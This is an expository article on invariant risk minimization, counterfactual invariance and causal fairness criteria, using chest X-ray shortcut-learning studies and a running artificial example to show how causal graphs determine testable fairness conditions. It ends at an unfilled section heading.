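# Invariant Risk Minimization and Counterfactual Invariance: Robust Prediction and Fairness under Causal Structure

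## Why accurate models rely on the wrong features

Counterfactual invariance and invariant risk minimization (IRM) are related machine learning ideas that aim for predictors that do not depend on accidental features of the data. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) calls a predictor counterfactually invariant if changing an attribute that ought not to matter leaves its prediction unchanged. IRM, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features whose relation to the outcome is stable across sources of data, such as different hospitals. Both ideas draw on causal inference and bear on two problems that researchers long treated separately: models that fail in a new place, and models that treat groups of people differently.

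X is the input, such as a chest X-ray, and Y is the label, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. A predictor f takes X and returns a guess at Y. Z is the attribute that should not affect the guess, such as the hospital, the scanner or the patient's sex.

### Training by average loss

Nobody writes f by hand. A developer collects examples with known labels, chooses a loss function ℓ that scores how bad each guess is, and has a computer adjust f in many small steps so that the average loss over the examples falls. The target of this procedure, empirical risk minimization, is a low risk:

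R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

This is the expected loss on a new case from the same source as the training data. The formula does not depend on why some part of X is associated with Y. For the usual losses, the f with the lowest risk is the probability of Y given everything in X, which for an X-ray includes any mark the hospital has left in the corner of the image. Unless the visible signs of disease determine the diagnosis, using a mark that carries extra information about Y lowers the risk further. More data from the same source does not fix this, because it only brings f closer to a predictor that uses the mark.

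In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured the effect on real X-rays. They trained neural networks on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept images from an Indiana hospital network for an outside test. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai data (34.2%) than in the NIH data (1.2%). A network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of images from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, but the network could also identify the hospital from most other regions of an image.

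The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the image, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data from Mount Sinai and NIH. The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new pooled images. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, because knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients from the same hospital. In Indiana, its AUC was 0.815.

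That last drop is weak evidence on its own. The Indiana patients were all outpatients, only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the data sets were labelled differently. The pooled network also did no worse in Indiana than networks trained on a single hospital (0.725 and 0.756), which suggests that 0.931 overstated how well it detects pneumonia. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Zech and colleagues drew training cohorts of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on pooled images but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

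In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) made the association perfect. They selected images from a public X-ray dataset so that every enlarged heart was imaged with the beam in one direction and every normal chest with the beam in the other. Although all the labels were correct, the trained model's accuracy fell from 97.9% on validation images with the same pairing to about 40% on images with the pairing reversed.

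In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) called such rules shortcuts because they do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder, more realistic conditions. Testing on held-out examples does not catch shortcuts, because those examples come from the same source and contain the same association. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, a model memorizes chance patterns and fails the held-out test too. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes cases where networks, unlike the ideal predictor, rely on one feature over another that predicts the label better.

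A model does not necessarily use an association that is present in the data, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) stresses. The review describes a benchmark of 20 large pathology models on tissue images from 34 medical centres, in which several models grouped the images more by centre than by biology. Such grouping shows that information about the centre is available to a diagnostic model. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to manipulate the cue or break its link with the label, as Zech and Zhang did.

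### Causal vocabulary

Data alone can show which variables are associated, but not why. A causal graph represents the explanation with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effect, such as from pneumonia to a cloudy patch on the X-ray.

An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. Sending a patient to a different hospital's scanner is an intervention on Z, whereas selecting patients who went there anyway is observation. A potential outcome is the value a variable would have taken for the same individual under an intervention. For example, X(z) is the X-ray a patient would have had at hospital z. In practice, only one of these X-rays exists for each patient, so we cannot compare X(z) directly across hospitals.

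Y and Z can be associated even when neither causes the other. One reason is confounding, where the two share a common cause. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, people who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, so positive reviews and "helpful" votes rise together. Another reason is selection, where the association comes from how the data were chosen. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, genre helps predict the rating.

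In *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) deliberately introduced selection into a set of chest X-rays by dropping healthy women until 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. An ordinary network then scored higher than three alternatives on test images with the same split, but its performance fell quickly as the split weakened and reversed.

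A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it. If two unrelated diseases can each put a person in hospital, then among inpatients, having one makes the other less likely. Selection works the same way, with entry into the data set as the collider.

These pieces are enough to determine from a graph which variables are independent. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases that share the same value of it. A path through an intermediate step (A → B → C) or a common cause (A ← B → C) carries association unless we condition on B. A path through a collider (A → B ← C) carries association only if we condition on B or on an effect of B. Two variables are independent, given the variables we condition on, if no path between them carries association. Suppose severe illness sends patients to a particular hospital and raises their risk of death, and nothing else connects hospital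 to death. Then hospital and death are associated overall, but not among equally ill patients.

Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst, not the graph, to determine which associations are spurious. For each application, the analyst has to decide, for example, whether it is legitimate to use a film's genre to predict its rating.

### Three measures of fairness between groups

Reliance on Z also produces unequal errors. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect arterial disease in images from two scanners of the same make and model. When disease was correlated with the scanner in the training data, the network was biased towards predicting "diseased" for images from one scanner and "healthy" for images from the other. This gap between scanners grew with the strength of the correlation, and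 a network trained without the correlation showed no notable gap. The same bias would clearly be discrimination if Z were sex instead of the scanner.

Deleting Z from the data is no remedy. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point to redundant encodings, meaning other features from which a model can reconstruct the attribute. Researchers therefore put conditions on the predictions themselves. Three are standard; the symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given":

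- Demographic parity, or independence: f(X) ⊥ Z. The predictions have the same distribution in every group.
- Equalized odds, or separation: f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Among people with the same true label, the predictions have the same distribution in every group, so for a yes-or-no predictor the error rates are equal.
- Calibration by group, or sufficiency: Y ⊥ Z | f(X). A given prediction means the same chance of disease whichever group the patient belongs to.

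Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds because they saw two flaws in demographic parity. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another at the same rate. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in their base rate, the share of people with Y = 1, whereas equalized odds always allows one.

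When base rates differ, the three conditions generally conflict. Demographic parity requires that the prediction carry no information about Z, and calibration by group requires that Z add nothing about Y once the prediction is known. Together they imply that Z carries no information about Y, which contradicts the different base rates. Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds when the label is binary. Under equalized odds, all groups have the same true-positive and false-positive rates, and a group's share of positive predictions is the average of these two rates, weighted by its base rate. Groups with different base rates therefore have different shares, unless the two rates are equal and the predictor is useless.

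The remaining pair, equalized odds and calibration by group, has caused the most public argument. For a yes-or-no predictor, let p be a group's base rate, FPR the share of healthy people flagged as sick, FNR the share of sick people missed, and PPV the share of flagged people who really are sick. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the identity that ties them together:

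FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the PPV is 70% and the FNR is 30% in both groups. The false-positive rate must then be 30% in a group with a base rate of 50%, and about 13% in a group with a base rate of 30%. Separate thresholds for each group can equalize the error rates, but in a worked case in *Data Governance* with the same base rates, they reduced the PPV in the group with the lower base rate from 68.5% to 53.9% and overall accuracy from 75.1% to 72.9%.

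Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version for probability scores. A score that is calibrated within each group can have the same average across groups for people who are truly positive, and likewise for those who are truly negative, only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Even meeting all these conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. They connect the result to the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of re-arrest, in which both sides could be right. Critics had shown that its errors fell unequally on Black and white defendants, and its defenders answered that its scores were equally well calibrated for both.

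Someone therefore has to choose a metric, and the metrics alone give no basis for the choice. Hardt and colleagues showed that situations can differ in causal structure, and perhaps in what fairness intuitively requires, yet give identical results on any test that uses only the predictions, labels and groups. This is a strong reason to draw the causal graph before choosing.

### A running example

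A small artificial example shows the mechanism exactly. Half of all patients have a disease (Y = 1) and half belong to a patient group (Z = 1). Each image contains a sign and a marker. The sign, perhaps a shadow on the lung, agrees with Y 80% of the time, whatever Z is. The marker, like Zech's metal token, always equals Z. In the training data, Y equals Z in 90% of cases. The causal graph has an arrow from Y to the sign and an arrow from Z to the marker. A dashed line between Y and Z represents an association due to confounding or selection. Prediction here is anti-causal because the label causes part of the input.

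A rule that follows the sign is right 80% of the time in training, and a rule that follows the marker is right 90% of the time. A predictor can also combine the two. When both are present, the chance of disease is

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.72 / 0.74 ≈ 97%

The same calculation for each kind of image gives:

| Marker | Sign | Share of training images | Chance of disease | Best guess |
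|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 37% | 97% | diseased |
| present | absent | 13% | 69% | diseased |
| absent | present | 13% | 31% | healthy |
| absent | absent | 37% | 3% | healthy |

The best guess matches the marker in every row. The sign shifts the probability but never changes that guess, so the most accurate yes-or-no predictor on the training data ignores the sign, the only medical evidence in the image, and is right 90% of the time. It would do no better than a coin toss at a hospital where Y and Z are unrelated. A weaker association would also produce this predictor, as long as Y and Z agree more often than Y and the sign do.

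An analyst who wants a predictor that follows the sign must first state what the prediction must not depend on, then draw the causal graph and derive from it a condition that observed data can test. Training uses a penalty if the data record Z, or several environments (sources such as hospitals or years) if they do not. The analyst then checks the trained model for leftover dependence on Z, predicts how it will behave when the association changes, and chooses the fairness metric that fits the graph. The analyst can then judge whether fairness reduces accuracy, and try the method on language models, where the sign and marker are not clearly identified in advance.

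## State what the prediction must not depend on

The analyst first chooses Z and then decides what "must not depend on Z" means. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to Z if, with probability 1,

f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) for all values z and z'

As before, X(z) is the input under an intervention that sets Z to z. If Z is the hospital, a patient must get the same prediction whichever hospital takes the X-ray. In the running example, changing Z adds or removes the marker but does not affect the sign, so a rule that uses only the sign is invariant. The predictor that combines the sign and the marker is not invariant, because removing the marker from an image that shows both lowers the estimated chance of disease from 97% to 31%.

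In a stress test, someone edits an input in a way that should not matter and compares the two predictions. A tester might change "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review and check that the predicted sentiment stays the same. The definition covers all counterfactual pairs, and these two reviews are only one of them. One changed prediction therefore shows that f is not invariant, but f could pass any number of these tests and still not be invariant.

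Even the negative result depends on the assumption that the edit has the same effect as a real change in Z. To vary the sentiment of Amazon reviews, Veitch and colleagues replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa, which they describe as giving a limited set of pairs. A customer who had disliked the shoes would probably have written a different review, not the same one with "great" replaced by "bad".

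### Three parts of the input

Because nobody could list every feature of a text and its causes, Veitch and colleagues divide X only by its causal relations to Y and Z. In their product review example, Y is whether readers vote a review helpful and Z is its sentiment. Readers vote based on the text, so prediction runs in the causal direction. In their film review example, Y is the star rating and Z is the genre. Reviewers write the text to express their rating, so prediction is anti-causal. The table illustrates the three parts of X.

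| Part of X | Product reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected by Z | the topic, if sentiment has no influence on it | general complaints such as "a waste of money" |
| Unrelated to Y (no causal link to it) | words of praise that readers ignore when they vote | words that only indicate the genre, such as "haunted" |
| Tied to both | extra detail, if enthusiastic reviewers write more and readers value it | the name of an actor who appears in good comedies but in bad films of other genres |

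A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it uses only the part of X that Z does not affect. This part need not be a separate word or image region. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example in which X is 0 or 1 at random when Z = 0, and 2 or 3 at random when Z = 1. Z changes X but never changes whether X is even, so a predictor that depends only on whether X is even is invariant. If Z affects every input, a constant predictor may be the only invariant one.

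The marker in the X-rays belongs to the part unrelated to Y, so a predictor that ignores it loses only a shortcut. Ignoring the part tied to both discards useful information. For example, an invariant predictor of helpfulness cannot use the extra detail that comes from enthusiasm, even though readers value it. An analyst who thinks it is legitimate to use that detail should choose a different requirement.

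Veitch and colleagues call the association between Y and Z purely spurious when this conflict does not arise:

Y ⊥ X | (the part of X not affected by Z), Z

Once Z is known, the part of X that Z does not affect carries all the information X has about Y. The running example meets this condition because the marker adds no information about disease once Z is known.

### Counterfactual fairness

When Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They start from a causal model with background variables U, which stand for the unobserved factors that make one person differ from another. Write f_z(U) for the prediction a person would get with Z set to z. For a person with X = x and Z = z, they require that

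P(f_z(U) = y | X = x, Z = z) = P(f_z'(U) = y | X = x, Z = z)

for every prediction y and every other value z'. Computing the right-hand side takes three steps: infer U from what is known about the person, set Z to z', and recompute everything that Z affects, including the prediction. Fawkes and Evans proved that this definition is equivalent to that of Veitch and colleagues. The equivalence holds for a predictor that always returns the same output for the same input. A predictor that adds fresh random noise in each counterfactual world could pass the test of Kusner and colleagues without ever giving two equal predictions.

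One of their examples shows how ignoring Z can make a predictor unfair. A car insurer wants to predict accident rates (Y) from a preference for red cars (X). Aggressive drivers (U) prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group (Z) also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. In a linear version, X = αZ + βU and Y = γU. A prediction based on X alone charges the group more, although the insurer never looks at race. Regression on both X and Z gives

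f = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)Z = γU

The second term cancels Z's contribution to X, so the fair predictor here needs Z as an input. Whether the regression is fair depends on the causal graph. If race also affected the accident rate, for instance through discrimination, it would no longer be fair.

A counterfactually fair predictor can treat two people with the same X differently. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic objected that counterfactual fairness would treat a law school applicant who did well despite a severe disability as an average applicant without one. Ricardo Silva, a co-author of *Counterfactual Fairness*, disagrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). Silva considers two applicants with the same grade average x, of whom only the first has the disability. Suppose the disability never raises anyone's grades. Then the first applicant would have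 had at least x without it, and the second would have had at most x with it. A predictor that takes a weighted average of each applicant's two potential grades, with and without the disability, is counterfactually fair, and if the weights are positive it ranks the first applicant at least as high as the second. This answers the objection in principle, but each applicant's unobserved grade has to come from a causal model.

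The analyst also has to list the protected attributes, Z, carefully. Counterfactual fairness allows a predictor to use causes of Z, so if Z includes a person's race but not their mother's, the predictor may use the mother's race. Kusner and colleagues reply that the list is then incomplete and should include the mother's race too.

### Requirements on groups and averages

Distributional invariance is a weaker requirement, under which a change in Z may alter individual predictions as long as their distribution in a group stays the same. If W describes the group, for example by age, Fawkes and Evans define it as

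P(f(X(z)) = y | W = w, Z = z) = P(f(X(z')) = y | W = w, Z = z)

Counterfactual invariance implies this for every choice of W, but the reverse is not true. Fawkes and Evans give a counterexample with two independent fair coin flips, Z and U, and the variable Z XOR U, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. To turn this into a predictor in the running example, suppose a meaningless speck appears at random on half of the X-rays, and f returns "diseased" when an image has the marker or the speck but not both. Half of all patients get "diseased" whatever Z is, but changing Z reverses the prediction for every patient.

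Conditioning on the whole image, as Kusner and colleagues do, exposes the problem, because patients with the same image all have the same prediction, and after the change they all have the opposite one. They reject requirements that constrain only the average because half of the people could suffer strong discrimination while the other half benefit from it. They point out that anyone who replies that no such balancing occurs is making "a counterfactual claim in disguise".

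A predictor is risk invariant if it has the same expected loss on every distribution in a stated family, a condition that doesn't involve individual counterfactuals. For anti-causal problems such as pneumonia detection, Makar and D'Amour use the family in which P(Z | Y) varies but P(Y) and the process by which Y and Z produce X stay fixed. The proportion of women among the sick and among the healthy can then take any value, while the overall rate of pneumonia stays the same.

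In this setting, counterfactual invariance implies risk invariance, but again the reverse is false. The speck predictor is wrong half the time for every combination of Y and Z, so its error rate is 50% on every distribution in the family. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) describes the two requirements as equivalent when the association is purely spurious, but its analysis excludes causal effects that cancel exactly, as they do in the speck example.

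The difference also matters less for a good predictor than for an arbitrary one. Makar and D'Amour assume that the features through which Y affects the image can be recovered from the image. Under this assumption, the best risk-invariant predictor uses only those features, and it is also counterfactually invariant because Z does not affect them. Invariant risk minimization has a different requirement, that one classifier be optimal in every environment.

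### Permitting some causal routes

Counterfactual fairness forbids any overall effect of Z on the prediction, which can be too strict. *SPARC* (2024), a paper on path-specific fairness, gives the example of diseases that occur mostly in one sex, where the effect of sex on the diagnosis is informative. In a better-known case, graduate admission at Berkeley in the 1970s, the university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied more often to competitive departments. Within departments, their acceptance rate was slightly higher.

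Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, do not treat the effect of Z through department choice as unfair. They require a decision to match the one the person would have received had Z been different along the unfair routes only. Kusner and colleagues also accept this effect if applicants choose their department freely. The causal graph shows that the route exists, but an analyst who thinks the choice was not free could use the same graph and reject it as unfair.

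Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, write the requirement as a nested counterfactual. Suppose an employer's decision f depends on gender Z and on job-relevant characteristics C, which gender may affect. If only the direct effect of gender is unfair, the requirement is

f(z', C(z)) = f(z, C(z))

The left-hand side changes the applicant's gender but keeps the applicant's actual characteristics. Nabi and Shpitser find the same idea in a US appeals court's test for discrimination, which is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". Which routes are unfair depends on the job. For example, a fitness test may be a legitimate reason for men and women to have different chances of getting a construction job, but not an accounting job.

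Routes can also share steps. In an example from *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022), race affects educational opportunities, which affect applicants' preparation for college and their test scores. Preparation also affects the scores. An admissions committee may accept race's influence through preparation but not through the direct route from opportunities to scores, which may reflect access to test coaching. To check for influence through the direct route, the analyst recomputes each applicant's test score with the opportunities the applicant would have had as a member of another race, but with the applicant's actual preparation.

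In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) label variables instead of judging each route from Z to the prediction. Their sceptical approach treats every route as a problem unless it passes through a "resolving variable", which Z influences in an acceptable way, such as department choice. Their benevolent approach permits every route except those through a proxy for Z, such as a person's name.

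A prediction can avoid depending on a forbidden route and still use variables on it. Chiappa and Gillam estimate the unfair effect and remove it from the affected inputs. If an unfair route lowers a group's test scores by 10 points, their method adds 10 points to each of that group's scores and keeps the remaining differences between individuals.

A predictor that uses only inputs that Z does not affect satisfies every path-specific requirement. Counterfactual fairness alone does not guarantee this, because effects along different paths can cancel. In the insurer's fair predictor, for example, the direct effect of race offsets the effect through car colour, so the predictor violates a rule against direct effects. Conversely, a predictor in the Berkeley example that uses department choice can satisfy a path-specific requirement but not counterfactual fairness. Nilforoshan and colleagues show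 that the two requirements are equivalent when the analyst rules out the combined effect of all paths.

### Counterfactuals about race and sex

If Z is the hospital, X(z') has a clear meaning, because the patient could have gone to the other hospital. It is much less clear what it would mean for the same person to have another race. Nilforoshan and colleagues trace the difficulty to the statistician Paul Holland's maxim, "no causation without manipulation". They also cite Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who argue that an analyst has to specify what changing a person's race would consist of.

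Anthis and Veitch illustrate the problem with Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant whom a judge or an algorithm rates as high-risk from a file on his homes, jobs and arrests. A counterfactual White Bob might have been born to White parents, or his parents might have been born to White parents. He might have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood or in a majority-White one. Each version of Bob would have a different file, so a predictor could be fair under one version and unfair under another.

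Kusner and colleagues reply that "race" is shorthand for many specific interventions, some of which are possible one at a time. For example, employers can randomize the names on job applications, which changes the race that a reader perceives. Silva likewise accepts that there may be no single intervention on every aspect of race, but denies that this rules out every aspect of race as a cause. These replies are convincing responses to the claim that race cannot be a cause at all, but they do not show which file the White Bob would have had.

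Kilbertus and colleagues propose intervening on a proxy, such as the name, and requiring the distribution of predictions to stay the same whatever name the analyst sets. This requirement is precise, and it suits a CV in which little besides the name reveals race. It does not cover Bob's neighbourhood or his arrests unless the analyst treats those as proxies too. Anthis and Veitch do not resolve the ambiguity. They keep counterfactual fairness because it matches common intuition and the language of US courts, which ask whether an outcome would have been different but for a person's race or sex.

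A precise intervention would still leave part of the counterfactual unknown. In another of Silva's examples, test scores follow a normal distribution in each of two groups, and f is the number of standard deviations by which a person's score exceeds the group's mean, so the predictions have the same distribution in both groups. Whether f is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation ρ between the scores X(0) and X(1) that one person would have in each group. If ρ = 1, everyone would get the same prediction in either group. If ρ = 0.5, people two standard deviations above their group's mean would, on average, be only one above the mean in the other group. Even a randomized experiment cannot measure ρ, because each person's score can be observed in only one group.

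Makar and D'Amour avoid both problems by using risk invariance, and they cite Kohler-Hausmann's work on the ambiguity as a reason. Their family of distributions requires only that the proportion of women among the sick and the healthy can vary. Hospitals can observe this proportion, so nobody has to imagine a woman's X-ray as a man's. But risk invariance guarantees only average loss, not anything about an individual, so even the speck predictor would pass. It is a reasonable choice when the main concern is how a diagnostic model will perform at another hospital, but a poor one for a defendant like Bob, whose complaint is about his own score.

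## Draw the causal graph and derive a testable condition

Nobody can check f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) directly, because each patient has only one X-ray. But the data record X, Y and Z, and a causal graph implies that some of these quantities are independent of others. Veitch and colleagues use the graph to derive a signature, an independence condition that every counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy. If the graph is right, a predictor that violates this condition is not invariant. Satisfying the condition does not prove invariance, because the speck predictor satisfies it and is not invariant.

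An invariant predictor is a function only of X₀, the part of X that Z does not affect. If X₀ is independent of Z, the prediction is too, and if X₀ is independent of Z given Y, so is the prediction. To derive the condition, we therefore only need to check which paths between X₀ and Z in the graph carry association.

### Three cases

Take the anti-causal graph first, as in pneumonia detection. Y has an arrow to X₀, and both Y and Z have arrows to the part of X tied to both. Y and Z are also associated through a hidden common cause U, through selection, or through both. The paths are:

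- X₀ ← Y ← U → Z
- X₀ ← Y → entry into the data ← Z
- X₀ ← Y → part tied to both ← Z

The path through U carries association. So does the path through entry into the data, because every case in the data set has entered it, which amounts to conditioning on that collider. The part tied to both is a collider that nobody has conditioned on, so the last path carries none. Conditioning on Y closes all three paths, since Y is an intermediate step or a common cause on each. Every invariant predictor therefore satisfies

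f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

which is equalized odds. Among patients with pneumonia, a shadow on the lung is equally common at both hospitals. Among all patients, it is more common at the hospital with more pneumonia.

In the causal direction, the arrows between X and Y point the other way, as when readers vote on a product review after reading it. If the association between Y and Z comes from confounding, the paths are:

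- X₀ → Y ← U → Z
- X₀ → Y ← part tied to both ← Z

Y is a collider on both, so neither carries association unless someone conditions on Y. The condition is now

f(X) ⊥ Z

which is demographic parity. Conditioning on Y would open both paths, and an invariant predictor would then generally fail equalized odds. Suppose half of all reviews compare the product with a rival, whatever their sentiment, and f predicts "helpful" for exactly those reviews. Suppose also that readers find 90% of positive reviews with a comparison helpful and 50% of those without, against 60% and 20% for negative reviews. Then f predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. Among reviews that readers did find helpful, however, it predicts "helpful" for 64% of the positive ones (0.9/1.4) and 75% of the negative ones (0.6/0.8).

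Selection in the causal direction needs an extra assumption. Conditioning on Y closes the path X₀ → Y → entry into the data ← Z, which carries association, but it also opens X₀ → Y ← part tied to both ← Z. Veitch and colleagues therefore require the association to be purely spurious, meaning that X₀ is the only part of the text that helps predict Y once Z is known. This removes the route from Z through the text to Y and leaves only the selection path, so the condition is again f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

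| Direction | Source of the Y–Z association | Extra requirement | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y causes X | confounding, selection or both | none | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
| X causes Y | confounding only | none | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| X causes Y | selection only | purely spurious | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |

The table has no row for the causal direction with both confounding and selection. In that case neither condition follows, because selection leaves a path open unless we condition on Y, and conditioning on Y opens another path through the confounder.

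### The adjustment-set rule

All three graphs assume that nothing else connects X₀ to Z, which Veitch and colleagues call the main limitation of their paper. In their review example, product type is the common cause of sentiment and helpful votes, but it surely also affects what a review is about. If book reviews are more positive than clothing reviews, a predictor that uses only the topic will be associated with sentiment, even though changing the sentiment would never change its prediction. Enforcing f(X) ⊥ Z would then discard useful information about the topic.

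Fawkes and Evans give a more general rule that covers this case. A set of variables S is a valid adjustment set for Z and f(X) if averaging over S recovers the effect of an intervention on Z:

P(f(X(z))) = ∫ P(f(X) | s, z) P(s) ds

For every such set, a counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | S. The proof compares the predictions for people with the same s but different values of Z:

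P(f(X) = y | s, Z = z') = P(f(X(z')) = y | s, Z = z')
= P(f(X(z')) = y | s, Z = z)
= P(f(X(z)) = y | s, Z = z)
= P(f(X) = y | s, Z = z)

The first step replaces the observed input with the matching potential outcome, and the last step does the reverse. The second step uses the adjustment set, which ensures that among people with the same s, those with Z = z and those with Z = z' would have had the same distribution of predictions under the same intervention. The third step follows from counterfactual invariance.

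We can use the graph to check whether a set S is valid. S must block every path between Z and f(X) except the directed paths from Z to f(X), and it must not contain anything affected by a variable on those directed paths. In the anti-causal graph, Y passes the test. In the causal direction with confounding, the empty set passes, and Y fails if the part of X tied to both Y and Z affects it. In the review example, product type passes, so the right condition is f(X) ⊥ Z | product type. The analyst can check this condition only if the data include product type.

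Fawkes and Evans recover all the conditions of Veitch and colleagues this way. Their adjustment-set proof also avoids a technical assumption because it does not use X₀. Veitch and colleagues have to show that X₀ exists as a well-defined variable, which they do for a Z with discrete values.

### The running example

In the running example, disease causes the sign, so the condition is equalized odds. A predictor that uses only the sign meets it: in both patient groups, it returns "diseased" for 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. But 90% of the group with Z = 1 are sick, compared with 10% of the other group. The shares of "diseased" predictions are therefore

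Z = 1: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%
Z = 0: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%

An analyst who had drawn the wrong graph might see this gap as evidence that the predictor uses the marker, and try to remove the gap. Without using the marker, a predictor can do this only by ignoring the sign too. To return "diseased" for 50% of the images in each group, for example, a predictor could return "healthy" for about a third of the images with both sign and marker, and "diseased" for about a third of the images with neither. The marker would then count as evidence against disease. Among sick patients, the predictor would detect 54% of those with the marker and 86% of those without it, and its overall accuracy would fall from 80% to 57%. Adding a marker to an image could now change the prediction, which the analyst wanted to prevent.

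### Questions that settle the graph

Since the condition depends on the graph, the analyst needs to know how the data were generated. For text, *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) starts with which variable existed first. Order in time alone is not enough, because a common cause could have produced both variables. If someone produced Y on the basis of X, X is the cause, and vice versa. Summaries and grammatical annotations come after the text, so predicting them from the text is causal. An author's opinion of a product comes before the review, so predicting it from the review is anti-causal.

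The causal direction can differ between datasets for the same task. Jin and colleagues give the example of classifying a writer's intent, which is anti-causal if writers state their intent before they write and causal if other people annotate the intent after reading the text. The direction also varies in question answering. In SQuAD, annotators wrote questions about preselected passages, whereas in Natural Questions the search queries came before the answers. Researchers often pool such datasets without regard to direction, in which case no single graph describes the pooled data. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) treats the direction in sentiment analysis as something to discover.

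For images, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether digitally editing the image before it was labeled could have changed the label. If a dermatologist labels a photograph of a mole "suspicious" by eye, it could have, so the task is causal. If the label comes from a biopsy, editing the photograph would not have changed it. The biopsy result is a proxy for the cancer, which causes the mole's appearance, so the task is anti-causal. The same photographs can therefore require different graphs for different labels.

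The analyst also has to ask how examples entered the data. Castro and colleagues point out that patients get a biopsy only if the mole looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels is not representative of moles in general. This selection falls outside the three cases above, where entry depends only on Y and Z. If one clinic refers even mildly unusual moles for biopsy and another refers only alarming ones, the biopsied melanomas from the first clinic will look milder on average. Entry into the data is a collider between the mole's appearance and the clinic, so even a predictor that ignores every trace of the clinic can violate equalized odds.

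To answer such questions, researchers need records beyond the images and labels. Castro and colleagues list the annotation method and policy, label reliability, patient characteristics, inclusion criteria, and the scanner and protocol.

### The same X-rays under different graphs

Labels taken from radiology reports are a hard case. Castro and colleagues note that the radiologist may also have used blood tests or other results, even though the report seems to follow from the image. Suppose the labels in the running example came from such reports.

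If the reports mainly pass on a laboratory-confirmed diagnosis, Y is a proxy for the disease, so the graph is anti-causal and the condition is equalized odds, as before.

Now suppose that radiologists assigned the labels purely by eye. Half of the images in each patient group show the sign, and radiologists label 80% of those images and 20% of the rest "diseased". To build the dataset, someone keeps every case where Y equals Z but only one in nine of the others. This is the causal direction with selection, and the association is purely spurious because the marker adds nothing once Z is known. The resulting data match the running example exactly, with Y equal to Z in 90% of cases and the sign present in 80% of the "diseased" images whatever Z is. No amount of data on these variables could distinguish the two graphs, but both lead to equalized odds.

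The difference would matter if there were confounding. If radiologists read the images by eye but something else, such as blood tests, links their labels to Z, the causal graph with confounding requires f(X) ⊥ Z. The sign would then have to be equally common in both groups, but it appears in 74% of one and 26% of the other. So either Z affects the sign, or the graph is missing a connection between them. A likely candidate is the disease itself, which could cause the sign, change the blood tests and determine which hospital the patient goes to. By the adjustment-set rule, the condition would then be f(X) ⊥ Z given the true disease status. The analyst cannot test this condition if the data contain only the reports, which is a good reason to get laboratory results for at least some patients.

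### Selecting a structure from data

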